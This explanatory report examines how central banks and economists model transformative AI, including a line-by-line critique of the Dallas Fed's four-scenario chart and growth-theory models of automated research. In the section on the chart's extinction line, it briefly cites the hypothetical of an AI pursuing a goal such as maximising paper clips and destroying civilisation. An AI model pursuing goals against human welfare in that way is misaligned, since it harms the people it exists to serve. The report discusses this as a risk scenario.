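# How Central Banks Treat Scenarios of Transformative AI and Explosive Growth

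## What central banks forecast, and what counts as a transformative scenario

A central bank sets short-term interest rates for a country or currency area, chiefly to keep inflation low and stable. Higher rates discourage borrowing and spending, which holds prices down; lower rates do the reverse. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank of the United States, aims for inflation of 2 percent a year, and Congress also requires it to keep employment as high as the economy can sustain. Changes in interest rates take a year or more to have their full effect, so the officials who set them must judge where the economy is heading. Most central banks publish forecasts of growth and inflation for the same reason.

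Most central bank writing on artificial intelligence (AI) is about whether it will add a few tenths of a percentage point, or perhaps a full point, to yearly growth in productivity, the amount that people produce in an hour. A handful of publications consider much more extreme outcomes. In 2025, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, one of the Fed's twelve regional banks, showed scenarios of limitless abundance and human extinction on a single chart. In 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution in Basel that central banks own and use for joint research, modelled self-reinforcing growth.

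By then AI had become large enough to matter to the whole economy. In a speech titled *Artificial intelligence, growth and financial stability*, BIS general manager Hernández de Cos (2026) cites studies in which generative AI made workers 10 to 65 percent more productive at particular tasks. He expects the five largest technology companies to invest over a trillion dollars in AI across 2025 and 2026. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote of "standing in the foothills of the singularity". Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment*, a commentary on the Fed's new task force on productivity and jobs, opens with that line.

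### The quantities behind an interest rate decision

Potential output is the most an economy can produce without pushing inflation up. The output gap is actual output minus potential output, as a percentage of potential. When output is above potential, firms compete for scarce workers and materials, and prices rise faster. When it is below, workers and machines stand idle, and inflation tends to fall. A central bank therefore leans towards higher rates when it sees a positive gap and lower rates when it sees a negative one. Statisticians can measure actual output, but they have to estimate potential output, and they revise their estimates for years afterwards.

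Potential output grows as people work more total hours and produce more per hour. Trend productivity growth is the yearly rise in output per hour, averaged over booms and recessions, and AI might change it. Suppose output grows by 3 percent in a year when the central bank believes potential grew by 2 percent. The bank will conclude that the output gap rose by about a percentage point and will lean towards higher rates. If AI had in fact lifted potential growth to 3 percent, the gap did not change, and the higher rates put people out of work needlessly. A bank can just as easily make the opposite mistake. If it credits AI with gains that never arrive, it will keep rates too low and let inflation build.

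The example is close to the Fed's actual position. In October, Warsh told reporters that productivity growth was strong, that the economy had grown 2.4 percent in the first half of the year and appeared to have grown faster in the third quarter, and that inflation remained too high (*Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026). Nobody can yet tell how much of that growth is trend and how much is boom. New York Fed president Williams calls understanding structural change as it happens one of the most fundamental challenges policymakers face (*Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking*, 2026). Hernández de Cos expects AI to make this harder, because structural change can widen the errors in estimates of potential output and hence of the output gap.

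The natural or neutral rate of interest, written r*, is the real (inflation-adjusted) interest rate at which the economy runs at potential with stable inflation. In the Brookings podcast *Is the neutral rate of interest going ready to start climbing* (2025), Lukasz Rachel, an economist at University College London, describes it as the level at which rates settle once today's shocks have passed. A real rate above r* restrains the economy, and one below it stimulates. Nobody can observe r* directly, but Rachel's model puts it at about 5 percent in the 1970s and close to zero now. His interviewer, Wendy Edelberg, gives an example of how a wrong estimate could mislead policymakers. If officials believe r* is 0.5 percent and hold the real rate a percentage point above that, they think their policy is somewhat tight, but if r* is really 3 percent, their policy is very loose.

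Growth is one of the determinants of r*, the interest rate that balances saving against investment. When people expect to be richer in the future, they see less need to save and firms see more reason to invest, so r* rises. In Rachel's model, a change of one percentage point in growth moves r* by about one and a half points, a ratio that comes from economies growing at a few percent a year. Faster trend growth raises potential output, which is a reason for lower rates now, but it also raises r*, which is a reason for higher rates. *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that Kevin Warsh has in earlier speeches presented AI as a way to grow without worsening inflation, which could allow the Fed to cut rates.

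### Forecasts and scenarios

A baseline forecast is the single path that a central bank considers most likely and sets policy around. The Fed's closest published equivalent is its Summary of Economic Projections, a quarterly table of what each member of its rate-setting body, the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), expects. Members submit the outcomes they consider most likely for the current year, the next two years and the "longer run", according to FRED Blog's *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections, June 2026* (2026).

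The FOMC's growth projections are modest and barely move. The September 2026 medians for 2026, 2027 and 2028 were 2.3, 2.4 and 2.2 percent, according to Securities Times' *美联储FOMC经济预期*. Newsquawk's *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections* records a rise in the longer-run median from 1.8 to 2.0 percent earlier in the year. *Longer Run FOMC Summary of Economic Projections* (2025), a series in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database, shows that this only returned the median to its 2015 level.

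The longer-run figure is the rate to which a policymaker expects growth to converge. A policymaker who gives one assumes that such a rate exists. Economists call a path with a constant growth rate a balanced growth path, and they build their standard forecasting models around one. If an economy's growth rate kept rising, there would be no such rate to enter in the table.

A scenario is a path worked out from stated assumptions, with no claim that it is the likely one. Bank supervisors routinely use scenarios to test whether lenders would survive a deep recession that nobody expects. An improbable scenario can still deserve an official's time if its consequences follow from its assumptions, and if either the assumptions are plausible enough or the consequences are grave enough. A tail scenario is one that people judge improbable but whose effects would be very large.

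Warsh made the same distinction in November 2026, when he set out three paths for an economy with AI. Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) reports that he called them illustrative scenarios, not forecasts. (He used the term "SI", for super intelligence, which an executive order now requires federal agencies to use for AI.) In the most optimistic scenario, growth stays above its long-run average.

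### Level, growth rate and acceleration

People who say AI will "boost growth" may mean any of three things, and the differences between them matter more than most disputes over the numbers.

They may mean a level effect, in which the economy becomes larger by some percentage and then grows at its old rate. A speech on the Chicago Fed's website (2025) gives an example from recent data. If new, more efficient firms explain a jump in American productivity, the jump happens once and growth then returns to normal. A new technology could do more, according to the speech, by spreading through one industry after another.

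They may mean a permanently higher growth rate, say 3.5 percent a year instead of 2. That is a far stronger claim, because the gap with the old path then keeps widening. The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* notes that no permanent shift in growth has occurred since the Industrial Revolution. The American record supports this. Wynne and Derr's Dallas Fed article, *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, puts growth in output per person at about 1.9 percent a year since 1870, a period that includes electrification, the internal combustion engine and the computer. Electricity and the computer are standard examples of a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through the whole economy and prompts further inventions. Such technologies may well have kept growth at 1.9 percent, but none of them visibly raised it for good.

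Or they may mean acceleration, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. On a logarithmic chart, constant growth is a straight line. A level effect shifts the line up, a growth-rate effect makes it steeper, and acceleration bends it into a curve that keeps getting steeper.

The table works through an invented case in which output starts at 100.

| Path | After 10 years | After 30 years | After 50 years |
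|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent a year, no AI effect | 122 | 181 | 269 |
| Level effect: 10 percent more output at once, then 2 percent a year | 134 | 199 | 296 |
| Higher constant rate: 3.5 percent a year | 141 | 281 | 558 |
| Acceleration: 2 percent a year in the first decade, with the rate doubling every decade | 122 | 390 | about 27,600 |

After ten years, the accelerating economy is level with the economy without AI and behind the other two. The numbers were chosen to produce this result, but accelerating economies in general can look ordinary for years, so a decade of normal growth is weak evidence against acceleration.

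An economy that grows at 2 percent a year doubles in about 35 years. At 3.5 percent it doubles in about 20 years, and at 30 percent in under 3. A decade at 30 percent would multiply output almost fourteen times, as much as some 130 years at 2 percent.

Estimates that cover a limited period can also make a level effect look like a growth-rate effect. Wynne and Derr cite economists at Goldman Sachs who think AI could add between 0.3 and 3.0 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, with a median of 1.5. If growth rose by the median amount for ten years and then fell back to its old pace, the economy would remain about 16 percent larger than it would otherwise have been. Growth would be faster during the decade, but the lasting effect would be on the level of output.

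### Transformative AI, explosive growth and the singularity

Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The definition concerns the size of the change and leaves its form open. BIS economists use the term more narrowly, for a scenario in which AI improves itself and becomes a self-reinforcing engine of growth. Their milder scenario, a "bounded productivity boost" that raises trend growth by a constant margin, does not count as transformative in their vocabulary. Yet Hernández de Cos likens that milder case to the shift that came with the Industrial Revolution, so a large enough bounded boost would qualify as transformative under the usual definition. A reader who moves between the two literatures has to watch for this. (The BIS also has a "demand bottleneck" scenario, in which automation cuts workers' income until weak spending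 stalls growth.)

Explosive growth means either output growth many times the historical rate, often put at 20 to 30 percent a year or more, or growth whose rate keeps rising. In practice the two overlap, since an economy growing at 2 percent can reach 30 percent only by accelerating for a while. The BIS defines its scenario by acceleration and sets no threshold.

Wynne and Derr define the technological singularity as a scenario in which AI eventually surpasses human intelligence and brings rapid and unpredictable change to the economy and society. This definition doesn't specify a growth rate. In their benign version, machines learn to produce everything and scarcity ends. In the other version, the machines turn malevolent and humanity dies out, which takes output per person to zero. A singularity therefore need not bring explosive growth, and explosive growth does not require a singularity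 if machines could replace enough labour without surpassing human intelligence in general.

### How much authority each kind of publication carries

All of this material carries a central bank's name, so an unfamiliar reader could easily mistake a staff economist's chart for the Federal Reserve's view. But these types of publication differ greatly in how much they commit a bank or its officials to a view.

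Official projections carry the most authority, because the people who decide on interest rates supply the numbers. But FRED Blog's *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections, September 2025* (2025) warns that they represent neither a committee plan nor a decision on future policy. Members can also decline to submit projections, as Warsh did in June 2026. The committee's minutes carry similar authority. In the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for September, the reviews of markets and current conditions discuss AI in terms of business investment, imported equipment, more expensive consumer technology and heavy corporate borrowing.

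Institutions such as the BIS review their reports internally and publish them under the institution's name, which gives the reports more weight than any one economist's work. The BIS does not set any country's interest rate, however, and its report can inform policy but not bind it.

A speech by a governor or a regional Fed president gives only the speaker's views. The St. Louis Fed's *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, one of many recent speeches on AI and productivity, opens with the usual disclaimer that the views are not necessarily those of FOMC colleagues. A chair's speech has more influence in practice because the chair leads the committee and investors trade on what the chair says.

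Working papers, staff bulletins and blog articles express their authors' views, not official positions. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) state in their BIS bulletin, *AI and the global economy*, that their views do not necessarily reflect those of the BIS or its member central banks, and Wynne and Derr attach a similar disclaimer to their chart. A working paper usually carries more scholarly weight than a blog article because it includes a full model and has received comments from other researchers, but it is no more official.

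Conference talks commit the host central bank least of all, because many of the speakers are guests. Reuters' *AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026) reported that AI came up in every discussion at the European Central Bank's annual forum in Sintra in the summer of 2026. Those who warned the governors about AI included a university professor and an economist from an investment firm.

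Explosive growth and extinction have so far appeared only in publications that do not bind the people who set interest rates. An article by two Dallas Fed researchers discusses both, while the BIS's report and its general manager's speech discuss explosive growth but not extinction.

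## The Dallas Fed chart, line by line

The chart comes from a short article by Mark Wynne, a vice president and associate director of research at the Dallas Fed, and Lillian Derr, a research analyst there. The bank published it on its website on 24 June 2025. Much of the article covers ordinary questions, such as how many firms use AI (10 to 50 percent in most surveys) and whether it makes workers more productive. The extreme scenarios take up about three paragraphs near the start.

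The chart shows GDP per person in the United States from 1870 to 2024, and four coloured lines extend it towards 2050. (GDP, gross domestic product, is the value of everything a country produces in a year.) The orange line continues the historical trend, and the green line adds a modest boost from AI. The red line shows a "benign" singularity, in which GDP per person shoots upwards, and the purple line shows human extinction, in which it drops to zero.

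The dollar amounts below are in 2024 prices and start from that year's GDP per person of $85,810, as reported in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product Per Capita for United States*.

### The orange line: 1.9 percent a year

At 1.9 percent a year, GDP per person would rise from $85,810 to about $140,000 in 2050, a gain of 63 percent. This only extrapolates past growth, but that growth has been very steady, returning to roughly the same path after two world wars and the Great Depression.

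Wynne and Derr's orange line represents the view that AI is the latest in a series of technologies that have kept living standards rising at their usual rate. On this view, AI contributes to the 1.9 percent growth, as electricity once did, and growth might well be slower without it. Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures*, a personal finance article from May 2026, mistakenly describes the line as trend growth with no AI effect.

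This matters when a forecaster adds an AI boost to the trend. Briggs (2023), one of the Goldman Sachs economists whose estimates Wynne and Derr use, warned in the presentation *The Economic Potential of Generative AI* that productivity growth was otherwise slowing. Briggs added that investment in information technology had driven much of the recent growth, so a forecaster could count some of the gains twice.

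It also means that if AI seriously disappointed, the economy would fall below the orange line, where the chart shows no scenario. Moneywise reports that Jim Reid, who heads macroeconomic research at Deutsche Bank, has pointed to this missing case, in which AI turns out to be "a damp squib", the investment bubble deflates and productivity barely improves. Such a path is plausible, since Wynne and Derr describe American productivity growth as sluggish for most of the period since the financial crisis of 2007–09.

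### The green line: 0.3 points for ten years

Wynne and Derr suggest that "a more reasonable scenario" might be one in which AI adds 0.3 percentage points to yearly productivity growth for the next decade. If people keep working the same hours, GDP per person then grows by 2.2 percent a year for ten years and by 1.9 percent after that. In 2050 it is about 3 percent above trend ((1.022 ÷ 1.019)^10 ≈ 1.03), or about $4,200, which matches the article's description of the difference as "only a few thousand dollars".

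The chart and the text differ slightly on this line, however. The text implies 2.2 percent growth, but the label on the chart seems to be 2.1 percent. Moneywise and Aigazine, a technology site, both give 2.1 percent, while Richey, in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, and Huxiu's *达拉斯联储AI预测图引争议* (2026) describe an uplift of 0.2 points, which is equivalent. Rounding does not explain the gap, because any trend that rounds to 1.9 comes to at least 2.15 once 0.3 is added, and Wynne and Derr do not explain it either. At 2.1 percent for ten years, the gain in 2050 is about 2 percent, or $2,800 a person. Moneywise estimates a similar gain, roughly $2,900, even though its article also gives the uplift as 0.3 points. Either way the gain is a few thousand dollars a person, so the discrepancy does not affect the argument.

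The choice of 0.3 matters far more. Wynne and Derr took it from the bottom of a range of Goldman Sachs estimates that runs up to 3.0 points, and a higher estimate would have produced a very different green line.

| Boost to yearly growth, for ten years | GDP per person in 2050 | Gain over the trend | Years of normal growth that the gain is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (orange line) | $140,000 | – | – |
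| 0.2 points (the chart's apparent label) | $142,800 | 2 percent, $2,800 | 1 |
| 0.3 points (the text) | $144,200 | 3 percent, $4,200 | 1.6 |
| 1.5 points (middle of the range) | $162,000 | 16 percent, $22,000 | 8 |
| 3.0 points (top of the range) | $187,100 | 34 percent, $47,000 | 15 |

With the 0.3-point boost, Americans in 2050 would have the income they would otherwise have reached about a year and a half later. With the 3.0-point boost, they would be about fifteen years ahead. These are all level effects. If the 0.3-point boost had lasted from 2024 to 2050, it would have raised income in 2050 by about 8 percent.

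Wynne and Derr write of "the next decade", while the Goldman Sachs economists start the decade only when roughly half of businesses have adopted generative AI. This difference doesn't affect the 2050 figures as long as the decade ends by then.

### What the 0.3 stands for

Wynne and Derr give no reason for choosing the bottom of the range. The original estimates come from *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, which Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues published at Goldman Sachs in March 2023. They used a database that breaks more than 900 American occupations into tasks. They judged that generative AI could take over 13 of the database's 39 kinds of work activity, up to a difficulty of 4 on a scale of 7, and they excluded jobs that people do mainly outdoors or with their hands. On these assumptions, AI could do about a quarter of American work.

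They then assumed that AI would displace 7 percent of workers, most of whom would find slightly less productive jobs, and that workers with partly automated jobs would become more productive. Together these effects would raise productivity growth by about 1.5 points a year for ten years, about as much as the electric motor and the personal computer each did.

Hatzius and colleagues also varied their assumptions, which gave nine scenarios in all. The 0.3-point figure comes from the one with "much less powerful AI", in which AI can skim a short article for its main point but cannot work out the interest cost of financing a new building. AI was already well past that level in June 2025, when Wynne and Derr chose this scenario. They mention in the same article that people commonly use AI for programming, and that an AI model for predicting protein structures had earned its developers half of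 a Nobel Prize in chemistry.

They also call 1.5 points the median estimate, but it is Goldman's baseline, the case its economists built first and then varied. The median of the nine scenarios is 1.3. The difference is small, but "median" suggests a spread of independent forecasts, and these are nine versions of one calculation, to which Goldman attached no probabilities.

A better argument for a number near 0.3, which Wynne and Derr do not make, is that firms may be slow to use what AI can do. Goldman's estimated boost falls from 1.5 points a year to 0.5 if the gains take thirty years to arrive instead of ten. Goldman also did not put the 1.5 points into its forecasts. In March 2023, Hatzius and colleagues left AI out of their baseline economic forecasts because they were too unsure of its capabilities and timing. That October the bank added 0.1 points to its forecast of American growth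 in 2027, rising to 0.4 points in 2034, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Goldman Lifts US, Global Long-Term Growth Forecasts on AI Boost* (2023). Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* reports that the bank's economists expected no measurable effect on American GDP before that year. A boost of 0.3 points is close to what Goldman was prepared to forecast, though far below what it thought AI could eventually add.

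Some economists' forecasts are lower. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, expects AI to add only 1.1 percent to GDP in total, compared with 15 percent in Goldman's baseline, according to *Goldman sees significant economic upside from AI adoption*. Goldman's economists attribute the gap to different assumptions about how much work AI will automate and how easily the workers it displaces will move to other jobs.

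More recent estimates are mostly higher. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, argue against explosive growth but consider 4 to 5 percent a year a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. That is 2 to 3 percentage points above the usual American rate, an increase in the upper half of Goldman's range. Klein (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, reports an investor's estimate that the share prices of the main AI companies imply about 1.5 extra percentage points of productivity growth a year for five to ten years. Nobody has shown that these higher estimates are right, but the chart leaves them out and shows nothing between the green line and the red one.

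### The red line: a benign singularity

The red line represents a world in which ever smarter machines have ended scarcity. Wynne and Derr call it "hypothetical". They did not base it on an equation or a set of numbers, although growth theorists have models that could produce a curve of this kind.

Richey reads the line as breaking away from the trend just after 2027. Huxiu, a Chinese business site, reads it as heading for about $500,000 per person. At 1.9 percent annual growth, the United States would reach $500,000 per person in about 2118. The line doesn't come from a model, so neither the 2027 date nor the $500,000 figure is an estimate, and $500,000 may just be where the vertical axis stops.

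Moneywise and Aigazine both call the red line exponential. The orange line is exponential too, because it grows by a constant percentage. The red line differs because its growth rate rises. If a curve becomes vertical, output reaches infinity on a particular date, which no real economy could do, so even someone who expects explosive growth couldn't take the top of the line literally.

GDP is also an awkward measure of a world without scarcity, because statisticians weight goods by their market prices, and a good that everyone can have without limit has a price near zero. Huxiu's article gives the example of someone who once bought encyclopedias and now gets better answers from a chatbot almost free, which can lower measured GDP even though that person is better off. If machines made nearly everything that cheap, measured growth would depend largely on whatever stayed scarce, such as land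 or human attention. GDP per person could then rise much less steeply than the red line even if people lived in great abundance.

### The purple line: extinction

Wynne and Derr note that malevolent machines wiping out humanity are a staple of science fiction, but that scientists in the field take the idea seriously enough to call for guidelines on AI development. Wynne and Derr call the line for this scenario hypothetical too.

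The scenario doesn't require malevolence. Huxiu describes a version more familiar to AI safety researchers, in which a system pursues a goal other than human welfare, such as making as many paper clips as possible, and destroys civilisation in the process.

The fall to zero is more a symbol than a measurement. GDP per person is output divided by population. If machines went on producing while the population shrank, the ratio would rise, perhaps enormously, and after the last death it would be undefined. The line falls to zero only if output collapses before the population does, or if GDP counts only output that people use. Wynne and Derr do not discuss this, and it hardly matters for their purpose, since extinction would obviously be bad whatever happened to GDP. But it does show that the line has little economic content. An economist could not use it to work out what would happen to output,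 prices or investment in the years before extinction.

### The reason for giving the extremes little weight

Wynne and Derr cover both extremes in one sentence. They see little empirical evidence today for putting much weight on either, but add that economists have explored the implications of each.

This was an accurate description of the economic data in 2025 and still is. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), finds that AI's effects on aggregate productivity growth appear small so far. It attributes the recent pickup in productivity to causes that were at work before generative AI spread. A later article in the same Dallas Fed series, *International comparisons show AI effect on productivity* (2026), reports a positive relationship across countries between an industry's exposure to AI and its productivity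 growth. That is evidence for a boost of some size, but not for acceleration.

But these data offer little evidence about the two extreme scenarios, which depend on what happens once machines surpass human intelligence. Growth can look ordinary until then. Past growth is no evidence at all about extinction, so how much weight that possibility deserves has to be settled on other grounds. The green line would not pass a strict empirical test either. The 0.3 points come from judgments about which tasks AI could perform, and as late as March 2026 a Goldman Sachs economist found no meaningful economy-wide relationship between AI adoption and productivity, according to Moneywise.

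Evidence about AI itself would be more useful, especially on whether it can speed up research. At the end of their article, Wynne and Derr cite work by Nicholas Bloom and co-authors showing that researchers in many fields have become less productive as new ideas grow harder to find, and they suggest that AI could help reverse the decline. As "intriguing evidence" they cite the protein model and a Google system that helps scientists generate hypotheses, and they conclude that AI might raise the growth rate of productivity as well as its level. They don't connect this passage to the red line, although faster discovery is the most obvious way growth could start to accelerate.

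Moll and Imas handle the question better because they separate the two kinds of evidence. They think AI's capabilities are already exploding, but that growth above 10 percent a year is extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years because they expect economic forces to delay the effect on GDP. This kind of argument can remain valid as AI improves, whereas the claim of "little empirical evidence" has to be checked again with every new model and data set.

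### How the chart spread

The chart reached a large audience months after it came out, when Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, shared it in October 2025. Aigazine then told readers that the Fed was "openly modeling both exponential growth and catastrophic decline". In fact, two staff researchers had drawn the lines without modelling either outcome. Wynne and Derr revised the article on 10 November. In their revision note, they mention only three added links to earlier work.

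The chart drew a second wave of attention in the spring of 2026. The Financial Times cited it, Reid built a note to Deutsche Bank's clients around it, and by 9 May Moneywise was calling it viral. In June, Huxiu likened it to *The Three-Body Problem*, the Chinese science fiction novel, and reported that some people mocked a forecast in which humanity becomes godlike, turns to ash or earns an extra 0.2 percent a year. Reid was still using the chart in July, in a discussion of whether AI could help governments grow out of their debts. In *AI's productivity gains are years away*, an article for Fortune, Rogelberg (2026) described the chart as "data" showing three outcomes for the future of AI, although only the part up to 2024 is data.

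Wynne and Derr put most of the necessary warnings in the text, not on the chart. They use the word "hypothetical" in their paragraphs about the red and purple lines, but the chart labels that Richey quotes are "Singularity: Benign" and "Singularity: Extinction". People who saw only the chart saw four lines on the same axes, under the name of a Federal Reserve bank. The article's abstract presents steady gains and a drastic change to the economy "in relatively short order" as alternatives, without indicating that Wynne and Derr consider the second improbable.

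### Lines without a model

Richey, a political scientist at Georgia State University, objects to the extreme lines themselves. They are not based on any model, regression or even spreadsheet, and he calls them "stories with axes". He does not object to the orange and green lines. He worries that the Fed, which has earned its authority by measuring things, makes Silicon Valley's predictions look more credible by drawing them next to 150 years of real data.

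Others value the chart for the opposite reason. Klein, who writes a newsletter on economics, recommends the article as impossible to beat for a wide range of views on AI and productivity. Huxiu's article calls the chart an honest picture of a moment when the old economic guides have stopped working and nobody has written new ones. Harford's *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* (2025) noted that when the chart first spread, published forecasts already ran from Acemoglu's 0.1 extra points a year to growth of more than 20 percent. By May 2026, AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) put estimates of AI's addition to yearly growth at 0.1 to 30 percent. Leaving out everything above 3 percent would have hidden much of this debate from the article's readers.

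This defence justifies mentioning the extremes, and Wynne and Derr were open about how little they believed in them, but it is a weaker justification for how they drew them. If the aim was to show the range of the debate, the chart omits most of it. It has no line for 4, 10 or 20 percent growth, though serious people have argued for each. Richey's complaint also applies, in a narrower sense, to the red and purple lines. Wynne and Derr state assumptions for both lines but do not work out a path from them, as a true scenario requires. The numbered axis suggests that they did, and two arrows labelled "hypothetical" would have conveyed as much.

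A model would have given readers assumptions to check, though it would not have made either extreme more likely. In a September working paper from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) derive modest, substantial and extreme paths for the American economy from one framework. In the extreme case, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP growth reaches 15 percent a year. A sceptic can dispute that share of the work, or accept it and dispute how much extra output would follow, but the red line has no stated assumptions to dispute.

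## How automated research could make growth accelerate

Growth theory can supply the assumptions that the Dallas Fed's red line lacks. In the standard theory, technology improves through research, at a pace that depends on how much research people do and how hard the next discovery is. If AI could do that research, better technology would fund more research, which would improve technology again. Growth accelerates only if this loop is strong enough, and economists have tried to work out how strong it must be.

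### Why growth has been steady

Economists describe the production of ideas with an equation:

dA/dt = δRA^φ

Here A is the level of technology, which determines how much people can produce in an hour, and dA/dt is how much it rises in a year. R is research effort, which for now means the number of researchers, and δ is a constant. The exponent φ measures how existing knowledge affects the search for more.

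Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, δRA^(φ−1). If φ is 1, a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at a constant rate. If φ is less than 1, the growth rate falls as technology improves unless the number of researchers increases. Economists describe this as ideas getting harder to find.

Bloom and co-authors, whose work Wynne and Derr cite, measured how quickly this happens. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a survey of the theory, uses their estimate for the economy as a whole. The estimate implies that research effort has to grow about three times as fast as technology, which corresponds to a φ of −2. To keep technology growing at 2 percent a year, research effort must therefore grow at 6 percent a year, doubling roughly every 12 years. If the number of researchers stopped rising today, technology would take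 about 117 years to double and more than 900 years to double again.

This explains how growth could stay steady for more than a century while the number of researchers rose enormously. The extra researchers roughly made up for the work getting harder. But better technology does not by itself produce more researchers. A country can move a larger share of its people into research for a while, but eventually research effort can grow no faster than the population. With a φ of −2, technology would then grow only a third as fast as the population.

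For most of history, better technology fed more people, and more people had more ideas for improving technology. Trammell and Korinek note that the economist Michael Kremer used a model of this kind to explain why population growth kept accelerating over a million years. That loop broke when higher incomes stopped leading to larger families. AI could restore it, because a richer economy can build more computers to do research.

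### The arithmetic of an explosion

Suppose that AI does all the research and that every 1 percent improvement in technology raises research effort by m percent. R is then proportional to A^m, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = g₀A^(1+ε), where ε = m − (1 − φ)

If A starts at 1, g₀ is the initial growth rate. The sign of ε depends on whether research effort rises fast enough (m) to make up for ideas getting harder to find (1 − φ). If the two are equal, ε is zero and growth is constant, as on a balanced growth path. If ε is negative, growth slows down. If it is positive, the growth rate at time t is

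g₀/(1 − εg₀t)

The denominator shrinks over time, so the growth rate rises, and the denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(εg₀). With an initial growth rate of 2 percent and an ε of 1, this happens at t = 50.

| Year | Growth rate | Technology (starts at 1) | Technology with constant 2 percent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 percent | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 4 percent | 2 | 1.6 |
| 40 | 10 percent | 5 | 2.2 |
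| 45 | 20 percent | 10 | 2.5 |
| 49 | 100 percent | 50 | 2.7 |
| 50 | no finite value | no finite value | 2.7 |

Technology first doubles in 25 years, then in 12.5, then in a little over 6. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into 50 years. Most of the acceleration comes near the end. After 25 years the growth rate is only 4 percent, which is high for a rich country but not unheard of.

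The date of the explosion is very sensitive to ε. It comes in year 100 if ε is 0.5, in year 500 if ε is 0.1, and never if ε is slightly below zero. Economists can't measure φ or m precisely enough to exclude any of these cases, so a date calculated from such a formula is not a reliable forecast.

No real economy could follow the formula to the end, because infinite output is physically impossible, as Growiec and Prettner (2026) point out in *The Economics of p(doom)*. The formula also leaves out the time it takes to build things. A chip factory takes several years to build, which hardly matters when technology doubles every 25 years but would delay progress if technology were supposed to double every few months. Energy supply, cooling and the limits to shrinking chips could also slow growth, and the world may contain only a finite number of useful discoveries.

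Even within these limits, growth could far exceed anything on record. Growiec and Prettner expect that after full automation, growth could rise towards the rate at which computing power accumulates, historically 20 to 30 percent a year, assuming energy does not run short. Trammell and Korinek note that human energy use equals less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the Earth's surface. If energy use grew by 30 percent a year, it would multiply five-thousandfold in about 32 years. An economy could therefore grow explosively for decades, though not centuries, before it reached that limit.

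### Machines that copy themselves and machines that improve themselves

In *Transformative AI*, a keynote talk at the Bank of England in June 2026, Anton Korinek (2026) described to central bankers two ways AI could raise growth: self-reproducing machines and self-improving machines. He and Trammell work out the effects each would have in their survey.

At present, a second excavator is not much use without a second driver, so a country that keeps adding machines to a fixed workforce gains less and less from each one. If robots could drive the excavators and do all the work of making more machines, including more robots, the workforce would no longer limit growth.

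Suppose that each year machines produce goods worth half their own value, their owners spend half of this output on new machines, and 5 percent of machines wear out. The stock of machines then grows by 20 percent a year, and output grows with it, even if nobody invents anything. If machines improve enough to produce goods worth their full value each year, growth rises to 45 percent. The growth rate keeps rising as long as machines keep improving at a steady pace, but it never becomes infinite.

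Trammell and Korinek call AI transformative if it makes machines a close enough substitute for workers to drive growth without them, regardless of the size of the change. They find that such AI would make growth much faster under almost any standard assumptions. Scarce land and minerals would slow growth, but natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income. Even with a resource share of 5 percent, full automation would multiply the long-run growth rate more than tenfold.

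It is less clear that self-improving machines would make growth accelerate. If AI automates research but production still needs people, output rises only in proportion to technology, and so does the number of computers society can afford. This means m is 1. With φ at −2, ε is also −2, and growth eventually slows.

Progress could be very fast for a time before it slowed. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The capacity of these chips has been doubling about every ten months. Even a temporary burst of progress could have permanent effects if the virtual researchers invented robots that could do everyone else's work.

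A φ of −2 is also an average for the whole economy, and φ appears to be much higher in the fields that matter most for AI. Chip efficiency has grown about five times as fast as the workforce that improves it. By the same reasoning, φ for chips is about 0.8, so with an m of 1, ε is also 0.8 and growth explodes. In software, the computing power needed for a given AI capability has roughly halved each year, which means efficiency has roughly doubled, while the number of AI researchers has grown a little more slowly. This also suggests a positive ε. Both estimates may be too high, because they credit all the progress to researchers in the field. Chip designers, for example, have also benefited from discoveries in other industries.

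The two kinds of machine reinforce each other. If machines also contribute more to production, better technology raises output, some of that output is invested in more machines, and those machines raise output again. In Trammell and Korinek's model, m becomes 1/(1 − α), where α is the share of output that machines contribute. When α is one third, close to its usual value, m is 1.5. When α is two thirds, m is 3, just enough to offset a φ of −2. So even if ideas get harder to find as quickly as Bloom and co-authors estimate, growth would explode once AI did all the research and machines contributed more than two thirds of output.

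### How much automation would be enough

Explosive growth may need much less automation of production than that. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which research in one sector helps research in others. For example, better software can speed up chip design, and better chips can run more AI researchers. The model includes both this technological feedback loop and an economic one, in which higher output finances more research. Growth becomes explosive in the model if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. This condition is similar to a positive ε, but it covers many sectors at once.

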